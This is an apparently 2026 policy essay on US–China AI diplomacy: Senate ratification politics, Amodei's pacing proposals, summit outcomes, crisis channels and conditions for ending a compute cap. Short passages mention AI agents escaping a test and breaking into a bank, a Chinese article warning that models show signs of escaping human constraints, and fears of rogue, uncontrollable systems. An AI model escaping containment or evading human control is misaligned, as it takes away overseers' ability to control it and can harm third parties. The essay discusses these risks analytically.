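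In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Major developers backed it, and policymakers' reactions were mixed, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law. Companies building the most advanced models would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this waiting rule to itself, according to Parekh.

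### Why some people distrust the offer

David Sacks, who was President Trump's White House AI adviser until March 2026 and remains influential, objected to both of Amodei's essays. In September he argued that lawsuits over harmful products should discipline the companies, and that the companies could slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He called the November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry writes the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

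Critics of the technology industry share some of this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was winning the race, and a pause suits whoever is ahead. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, describes "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the November proposals.

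By the logic of Kreps and colleagues' model, Amodei's endorsement may not reassure many senators. They can't easily tell whether he favors a limit because it makes AI safer or because it protects his company's lead. They may have similar doubts about the employees who signed the letter, though many of those employees own shares that could lose value if growth slowed.

Sacks would be a more persuasive endorser, just as a hawk is more persuasive about peace. He has also hinted at what he would accept. In October he said that some ideas in an Anthropic-written bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and he warned that this would eventually include much smaller companies. Raising the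 threshold might win over some opponents without much loss of safety, provided that smaller models remain less dangerous.

Companies and the government also disagree about military uses. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of those two companies then urged their own employers to keep similar limits. This dispute reverses the usual roles in arms control, since the manufacturer wanted the limits and the government resisted them.

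### American opponents of a deal with China

Some defense analysts oppose any AI agreement with Beijing. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would enforce an agreement against American companies, while the Communist Party would let Chinese ones ignore it. They think China wants limits because it is behind in advanced models and chips and would gain from slowing everyone else down. They also consider verification impossible. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can draft both legal briefs and phishing campaigns.

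Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China the chips, manufacturing equipment and expertise it needs, which they believe could preserve an American advantage for five to ten years. This partly conflicts with their view of verification, because the United States has to know where chips go to keep them out of China, and the same knowledge would help inspectors check a limit on computing power. If smugglers can defeat inspectors, they can probably defeat export controls too. The argument about unequal enforcement is harder to answer, because a Chinese company that secretly broke the rules with official approval would have little to fear from Chinese courts.

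Suspicion of China is also strong in Congress. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees criticized American firms for adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). Republicans will lose their committee chairs and control of the Senate's schedule in January, but a treaty would still need some of their votes.

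### Could Washington make companies comply?

A president who promised limits on AI might be unable to deliver them even with the Senate's consent. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* maps the agencies involved and finds that none is clearly in charge. The officials who know most about testing advanced models have little authority.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most expertise. The leading companies let it test their models voluntarily, but it can't stop them from releasing one. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. An executive order in June set up classified testing of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and encouraged companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but this is also voluntary. Treasury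 Secretary Scott Bessent has led the trade negotiations that produced the AI dialogue with China, but his department has little experience with AI.

The government can already restrict who uses a model, as the Commerce Department did when it used export rules to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. But a lasting limit on building models would probably need a new law, which means majorities in both chambers and usually 60 senators to end debate. If Congress refused to pass one, the result would be involuntary defection. Beijing therefore has good reason to ask what Congress and the companies have agreed to before making concessions.

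### Who decides in China

Authority over AI is also divided in China. Asia Society attributes this partly to Xi Jinping, who has spread responsibility among senior leaders instead of giving any one of them control.

| Institution or leader | Main concern | Possible role in an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | Diplomacy | Represents China in talks but can't direct the agencies below |
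| Cyberspace Administration | Online content and data | Already requires security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning | Oversees investment in data centers and computing |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industry and technical standards | Could write technical rules for companies |
| Security ministries and the military | Intelligence, policing and defense | Could resist inspections or limits on military AI |
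| Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff | Party discipline and security | Can bring warnings about AI to Xi |
| Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang | Economy and technology | Coordinates major state-backed AI programs |

The Chinese diplomats who meet Americans may therefore have no power over the people who would carry out an agreement. If Xi wanted one, he could presumably order the agencies to cooperate without waiting for the legislature, as Soviet leaders could. So American officials would need to know who advises Xi on the risks of AI, which is much harder to find out than how a senator intends to vote.

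Chinese officials have begun to take extreme risks more seriously in public. A government-backed safety framework, revised in September 2025, covers the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of human control. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, published in November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

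An essay does not commit Xi to anything. Dodge and Hochberg's argument would also suggest a less friendly reading, in which a country that is behind has every reason to urge caution on the country that is ahead. But the party is unlikely to print such warnings in its own journal if it wants Chinese officials to dismiss them. The essay at least makes it safer for an official in Beijing to argue for limits.

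Other officials have reasons to argue against them. The planning agencies see AI as a source of growth, and the military wants to use commercial breakthroughs. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) says that each country also sees the other as the problem. A Chinese official who suspects that safety talks are meant to hold China back can quote Americans in support. Dodge and Hochberg want to deny China advanced technology, and Willison reports that Amodei has warned against letting authoritarian governments build more powerful models than America's.

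The suspicion is hard to remove because useful cooperation on safety looks much like spying. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers say they can't judge a model's safety without access to it. Officials in Washington may hear this as a demand for American technology. When American companies let their government test models for military and intelligence risks, Chinese officials have more reason to see those companies as part of the US security apparatus.

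### More interests, more side payments

On a homogeneous issue such as SALT, presidents could win over many doubters with a single kind of side payment, usually more military spending. AI is a heterogeneous issue, because the people affected have different demands, some of which conflict. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, wants to sell to China. Amodei wants tight controls on those sales, and Parekh describes him and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as having been on opposite sides over China all year.

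Suppose 40 senators would support an AI agreement with China as it stands. If the other 60 all wanted more military spending, though in different amounts, the president could raise spending until the 27 more needed for ratification agreed. Suppose instead that 15 of the 60 want tighter limits on chip sales to China, 15 want looser ones, 12 want an exemption for start-ups, and 18 oppose any agreement. Beijing will accept the deal unless it tightens the chip limits.

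| What the president adds | Senators in favor | Beijing's response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | Accepts |
| An exemption for start-ups | 52 | Accepts |
| The exemption and tighter limits on chips | 67 | Refuses |
| The exemption and looser limits on chips | 67 | Accepts |

Only the last package succeeds, and it needs two different side payments and has no votes to spare. If looser chip sales drove away even one of the original 40 senators, the treaty would fail, and the president could not replace that vote by promising another senator tighter limits. If the treaty needed only a simple majority, the exemption for start-ups would be enough.

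Side payments could also undermine the agreement. An exemption for companies that use less computing power would please American start-ups, but it might also exempt Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips. Hawks would then complain that the deal limited only the United States. Side payments for nuclear treaties rarely cause this problem, because funding a new American bomber doesn't loosen the limit on Russian missiles.

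### Allies in the other country

Conflicting interests also create possible allies across borders, as they did at Bonn. Nvidia and China's economic planners would both gain from more chip sales. American businesses that rely on free Chinese models share an interest with the companies that make them, and The Record names Airbnb and DoorDash among the users. If an agreement protected some of this trade, these businesses might lobby for it in Washington, even if they did not care about AI safety.

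Scientists are another possible link. Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, helped convene a network of Chinese institutions that work on AI safety and has signed joint statements with Western researchers on risks that AI developers should never take. Scientists with similar contacts helped persuade Gorbachev to stop nuclear tests in 1985. "Pacing the Frontier", which employees signed, calls for an international effort. But Asia Society says that American officials, including those at CAISI, have not seriously engaged with China's safety researchers.

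These alliances are fragile because they can provoke the backlash that Putnam described. An American company that repeats Beijing's position on chips can be accused of putting profit before security. Chinese scientists who quote American warnings take a similar risk at home. Opponents of an agreement can help each other without cooperating across the border. If the Pentagon refuses to admit inspectors, Chinese generals have a better excuse to refuse them too.

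A narrower agreement would avoid many of these conflicts. Asia Society suggests starting technical exchanges with the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, since neither government wants others to gain these capabilities. Hardly any company makes money from helping people build such weapons, so the president would have fewer interests to win over. Such an agreement would be easier to approve in both capitals, but it would not address the speed of AI development, which the employees and Amodei want governments to control.

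## What do the US–China talks on AI show?

The American and Chinese governments have so far not agreed even to work together against chemical and biological misuse. They have discussed AI at five main meetings since 2024 but have published no signed bilateral agreement on it. Their separately published accounts match on some points, and officials on one side have made further claims in speeches and interviews.

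| Meeting | In both governments' written accounts | Claimed by one side, or only in remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 14, 2024 | Officials exchanged views on AI | Complaints about the other side |
| Lima, November 16, 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| Beijing, May 13–15, 2026 | A relationship of "strategic stability" | – |
| Washington, September 23–25, 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | An agreement to say "super intelligence" |
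| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | No specific step on AI | "Joint guardrails," and human involvement in military decisions |

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The Geneva meeting was the first that the two governments devoted to AI. The Americans complained that China was misusing the technology, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their access to it. They held no second round before Joe Biden left office.

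Biden and Xi Jinping got further in Lima, where they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States did not have to change its policy, because its 2022 nuclear policy review had already promised to keep a human involved. Neither leader offered a way to check the other's compliance, and Biden had nine weeks left in office.

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was mostly about issues other than AI. According to To Vima (2026), the White House presented it as a reset of trade relations, and Beijing as the start of a multiyear framework. The new Board of Trade seemed to leave AI and advanced chips "outside the room," as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* puts it. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful that the meeting had given AI a more pragmatic place in the two countries'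 talks.

An AI safety protocol was also discussed. Lizzi Lee, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, attributes some of the momentum for it to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that had been released to a limited group. Chinese officials first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out. Later they worried that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese networks remained exposed to them.

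News of a planned AI dialogue broke on July 21. Chinese commentators claimed Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). Three days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China would work with the United States to carry out the two leaders' consensus on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*, 2026).

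Trump played down the need for limits before Xi arrived in Washington. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On the day of the talks he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is," which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took to mean he still opposed guardrails. Xi said both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control.

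The summit still produced the most concrete steps so far. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists as its seventh item a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI."

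In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi again called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times. He spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The Chinese account includes Xi's call for communication and human control but does not mention guardrails, military AI or a November session of the dialogue (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026).

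The military claim comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who gave two versions of it in one interview the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not act on its own in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first, broader version would require a person to take part in every decision to fire, while under the second a general could order an attack and let machines choose the targets. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

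Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Did either leader plead politics at home?

Neither Trump nor Xi is known to have used Schelling's logic in bargaining over AI. Trump could have told Xi that Congress would reject a weak deal, and Xi could have replied that his generals would reject inspectors. Trump's public objection is that rules would slow American companies, which is his own opinion rather than a limit imposed by someone else. Chinese officials have appealed to principle. When a reporter asked in September whether the new dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, a foreign ministry spokesman answered that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

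The leaders may have said more in private. We know how Cyrus Vance used the need for 67 Senate votes as leverage against Panama because officials wrote it down and the State Department later published the records. Similar records of AI talks could stay secret for decades.

Politics at home did affect what the two sides could trade, most clearly in the dispute over chips. The Trump administration approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-line chip. Chinese AI companies wanted it, but Beijing held up the purchases. Lee describes a split between security hawks, who feared dependence on American technology, and officials who put development first. She suggested watching the shipments to see which camp was winning. By November, Bessent was reporting a "paucity of orders," which suggests the hawks were.

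The United States tightened its policy too. After a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and alleged Chinese spying, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new rules also cover computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

There is no sign that either constraint led to better terms on AI safety. If Chinese officials distrust American chips, an offer to sell more of them is worth less to Xi, so he has less reason to give anything in return. Trump's restrictions were also a weak constraint in Schelling's sense, because he could lift them himself. A ban passed by Congress would be harder for him to trade away, and Beijing could confirm that by reading the law.

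Paul Triolo, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, thinks relations will stay fragile unless both presidents restrain "hardliners at home." He sees the hardliners only as an obstacle, whereas Schelling would also see them as a source of leverage.

### Could Trump sell a deal, and does he want one?

Skeptics of an AI limit may think that China would cheat or that the danger from AI is exaggerated. Trump has insisted on beating China and resisted calls to slow down. If he proposed a limit, both groups would have some reason to reconsider, because he would be arguing against his own record.

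Trump's friendliness toward Xi may be weakening this advantage. In Shenzhen he called Xi "my friend," and Chuck Schumer accused him of loving to "bow down to our adversaries for a photo op." Schumer, a Democrat, would probably have attacked the trip anyway, so Republican reactions are a better test. The day after the meeting, the Republican chairs of two House committees published their warning about Chinese AI models, but it was aimed at American companies that use them. Trump has not yet asked Republicans to accept a limit, so nobody knows how many would follow him.

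Little suggests that Trump wants one. Within eight weeks he went from keeping AI "exactly where it is" to praising guardrails, but guardrails with no content are compatible with both positions. They let him respond to people who are worried about AI without restricting an American company. He may therefore resemble the extreme hawk in the earlier example, whose peace proposals are believable partly because he rarely makes them.

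### Xi's position

Xi has no obvious rival. China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and he began a third term as party leader in 2022. He also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In October 2025 the party expelled General He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice chairs. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced an investigation of the other, General Zhang Youxia.

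The removals may mean that Xi can dismiss anyone in the army, or that he can't trust even the officers he promoted himself. Both could be true, since a leader with the power to purge his generals may still fear them.

If Xi wanted limits on military AI, the purges should help him. Few officers would now risk objecting, much as Soviet generals became easier to overrule after Mikhail Gorbachev replaced his defense minister. Xi may also stay in power for many more years, which would make his promises more valuable than those of a president about to leave office.

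The same position makes it easy for him to refuse a deal. No voter or rival is likely to punish him for coming home from Miami without one. A party congress is due in 2027, and he has little reason to appear to give way to Washington before then. Officials who have watched the purges may also hesitate to tell him that a favored AI program is dangerous.

China's public position hardly changed as Xi's control over the army grew. Xi accepted human control over nuclear weapons in November 2024, when both generals were still in office. Two years later, with General He expelled and General Zhang under investigation, Xi was saying that AI should always be under human control. This position covers more than nuclear weapons but commits China to nothing specific. The purges may have removed people who could block an agreement, but they don't seem to have made Xi want one.

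### Trump's position

The Constitution bars Trump from being elected president again, and his term ends in January 2029, but he still firmly controls his administration. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had expressed different views on chip restrictions, but in November Bessent said that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions." Trump also approved the H200 sales over the objections of China hawks in Congress.

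This could free Trump to make a deal. He doesn't need to worry about reelection, and many Republicans who would distrust a Democrat's agreement with China might accept his. Losing Congress may even help, since a Democratic Senate did not block Ronald Reagan's missile treaty. Many Democratic voters want tighter control of AI companies, and Trump would benefit from an achievement. According to The Korea Times, analysts thought he went to Shenzhen to improve his standing after the midterms.

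But Trump can seek a quicker success in farm trade than in computing limits. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that a farm deal could help Trump after Republican losses in agricultural states.

The term limit also protects Trump from voters who want more caution about AI. Republicans who hope to succeed him in 2029 may compete to look tough on China, and Democrats would be giving a president they oppose a victory by supporting a deal. The talks so far better fit the case for expecting refusal, because neither Trump nor Xi has publicly offered to limit his own country's most advanced models.

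### Why the Senate has had no vote

A dialogue and a phone line don't oblige the United States to limit anything. Presidents can set up both on their own authority, so neither needed the Senate's consent. If the two governments wrote down the promise about military decisions without making it legally binding, it would be a political commitment, like the Iran nuclear deal. A 2022 law requires the executive branch to report important nonbinding documents to Congress, but legislators can't examine an understanding that exists only in an interview.

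Arrangements like these can lapse without anyone canceling them. After the single Geneva meeting, the two governments had to set up a dialogue again in September 2026. Ng reports that Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that there would be no trouble between their countries while both were in power. That may reassure Xi less than Trump intended, because Trump will leave office in about two years.

Informal steps can also last when they cost little to keep. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 without a Senate vote, and it outlasted the Soviet Union. A future president would likewise have little reason to cut a line for reporting AI accidents, but might well abandon an informal limit on American companies that kept costing them money.

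A binding limit would need either a treaty supported by two-thirds of the Senate or an agreement approved by majorities in both chambers. Congress would also have to require companies to comply. This can take years, and AI models can change a great deal in that time. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also covers private industry, the Senate gave its consent in April 1997, but Congress did not pass a law on inspections of private plants until October 1998, and American companies filed their first declarations in 2000.

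In China, the standing committee of the national legislature would have to ratify a treaty, and it would be unlikely to resist Xi. It would be harder to get ministries with different priorities to enforce the limit on companies the state is helping to grow.

### A phone line or a limit?

Specialists disagree about whether the talks should aim at arms control or risk reduction. Risk reduction is meant to keep accidents and misunderstandings from starting a conflict. It includes the new incident channel and the agreement on crisis communication that the two armed forces have promised to conclude.

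The main argument for risk reduction is that the two governments might agree to it. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thinks a sweeping agreement to slow AI is unlikely but sees a chance to cooperate on the worst dangers. Triolo favors guardrails, crisis channels and shared work on defense. He suggests that Washington at least consider whether China could use models like Mythos to protect its own infrastructure. Although the September summit brought no breakthrough, analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

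These steps also provoke little opposition at home. A phone line between two governments doesn't reduce any company's sales. Dodge and Hochberg's objections, that China would ignore limits and that nobody could verify them, are much weaker when applied to a phone line.

A phone line between the two governments could prevent a war by keeping one from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Supporters of limits are more worried that a company will build a system nobody can control. The line would let one government tell the other that this had happened, but it would not prevent it.

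Even for accidents, a call helps only if the other side believes it. Suppose American AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese bank, and Washington called to say it was an accident. Suppose also that Chinese officials think 20 of every 100 such break-ins are accidents and 80 are deliberate. They expect Washington to call after every accident, but also to claim falsely that 40 of the deliberate break-ins were accidents. The claim would be true in only 20 of the 60 calls, so a call would raise the officials' estimate of the chance that the break-in was an accident from 20 percent to only 33 percent.

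If Washington also had to hand over computer logs that were hard to fake, it might succeed with only five false excuses. Then 20 of 25 calls would be honest, and Chinese officials could be 80 percent confident that a given call was honest. But they might learn from the logs how the American model works, so a useful channel would raise some of the same fears of spying as inspections do.

A crisis line also works only if officials answer it. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The ministry's September list does not define an AI incident or name the offices that would handle one.

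Risk reduction could make limits easier to agree on later. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban treaty that August. But both followed the Cuban missile crisis, so the hotline may not have helped bring about the treaty. A communication channel could also make limits less likely if leaders treat it as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

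### When should a limit end?

A government may be more willing to accept a limit on AI if it knows how the limit could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that China and NATO members agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Better methods and data would still improve AI under the cap, and the governments would have to decide when to raise the cap.

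Finke examined past agreements on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, and the environment, and found that none had a specific test for when it had served its purpose and should end. Most instead have provisions for a country that wants to leave early. He then rated several possible conditions for raising the cap, four of which appear below.

| Condition for raising the cap | How well it tracks the danger | How easy it is to verify | How much freedom it leaves governments |
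|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI accidents for some time | Medium | High | Medium |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| A shared global AI project | Medium | High | Low |

An end date for the cap is easy to check, but companies could spend the last years before it preparing to race as soon as the cap ended. A rule based on accidents would give anyone who wanted to keep the cap a reason to stage an accident. Progress in safety is the best guide to the danger, but nobody yet agrees on how to measure that progress.

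Finke therefore proposes that governments impose the cap first and settle the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments could not agree on them in time, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A country could also leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a major AI data center has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

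Finke says little about how politics at home would affect the plan. Senators may find a temporary limit easier to accept than a permanent one. But they would be voting before anyone knew the conditions for ending it, and they might insist on approving those too. If the cap ends when talks fail to reach agreement after five years, a government that wants to build faster can reject every proposed condition.

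If the governments signed in 2027, the five years would run out in 2032, when the United States will elect a president and the Chinese Communist Party should be holding another congress. Leaders would have to decide whether to loosen the cap just when looking weak could hurt them most politically. The withdrawal clause would also let a president who campaigned against the agreement give notice on taking office in January and leave by late May.

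### Explanations that don't depend on politics at home

Trump and Xi might have achieved as little even without any domestic opposition. Sarah Kreps helped develop the theory of the ratification premium, but she did not mention the Senate when she told ABC News what the obstacles were. She said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together."

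Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If five of those months came from greater computing power and two from better methods, a cap low enough for both countries to reach would remove the American advantage in computing and cut the lead to two months. If each country instead froze its computing power at the present level, the United States would keep its whole lead. Washington would therefore prefer the freeze and Beijing the cap, regardless of what their legislators or generals thought.

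Verification is the same kind of obstacle. Even a president sure of the Senate's support would hesitate to limit American models without a way to check Chinese ones. The table compares the two types of explanation.

| Outcome | Explanation from politics at home | Explanation without it |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on advanced models | Companies, hawks and the Senate might resist | Neither side can easily check the other, and each hopes to gain by going faster |
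| Agreement on human control of nuclear weapons | Hardly anyone at home objected | Neither government wanted a machine to make the decision |
| Vague promises on military AI | Precise terms would start a fight with the armed forces | Precise terms would restrict weapons that both governments want |
| Few Chinese orders for H200 chips | Security hawks won the argument in Beijing | Washington could cut off the supply at any time |

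Both explanations fit each case, but politics at home better explains the timing of the new American chip rules, which came days before a summit that Trump wanted to go well. The scandal at Nvidia had made selling chips to China harder to defend, while the military balance had not suddenly changed that week.
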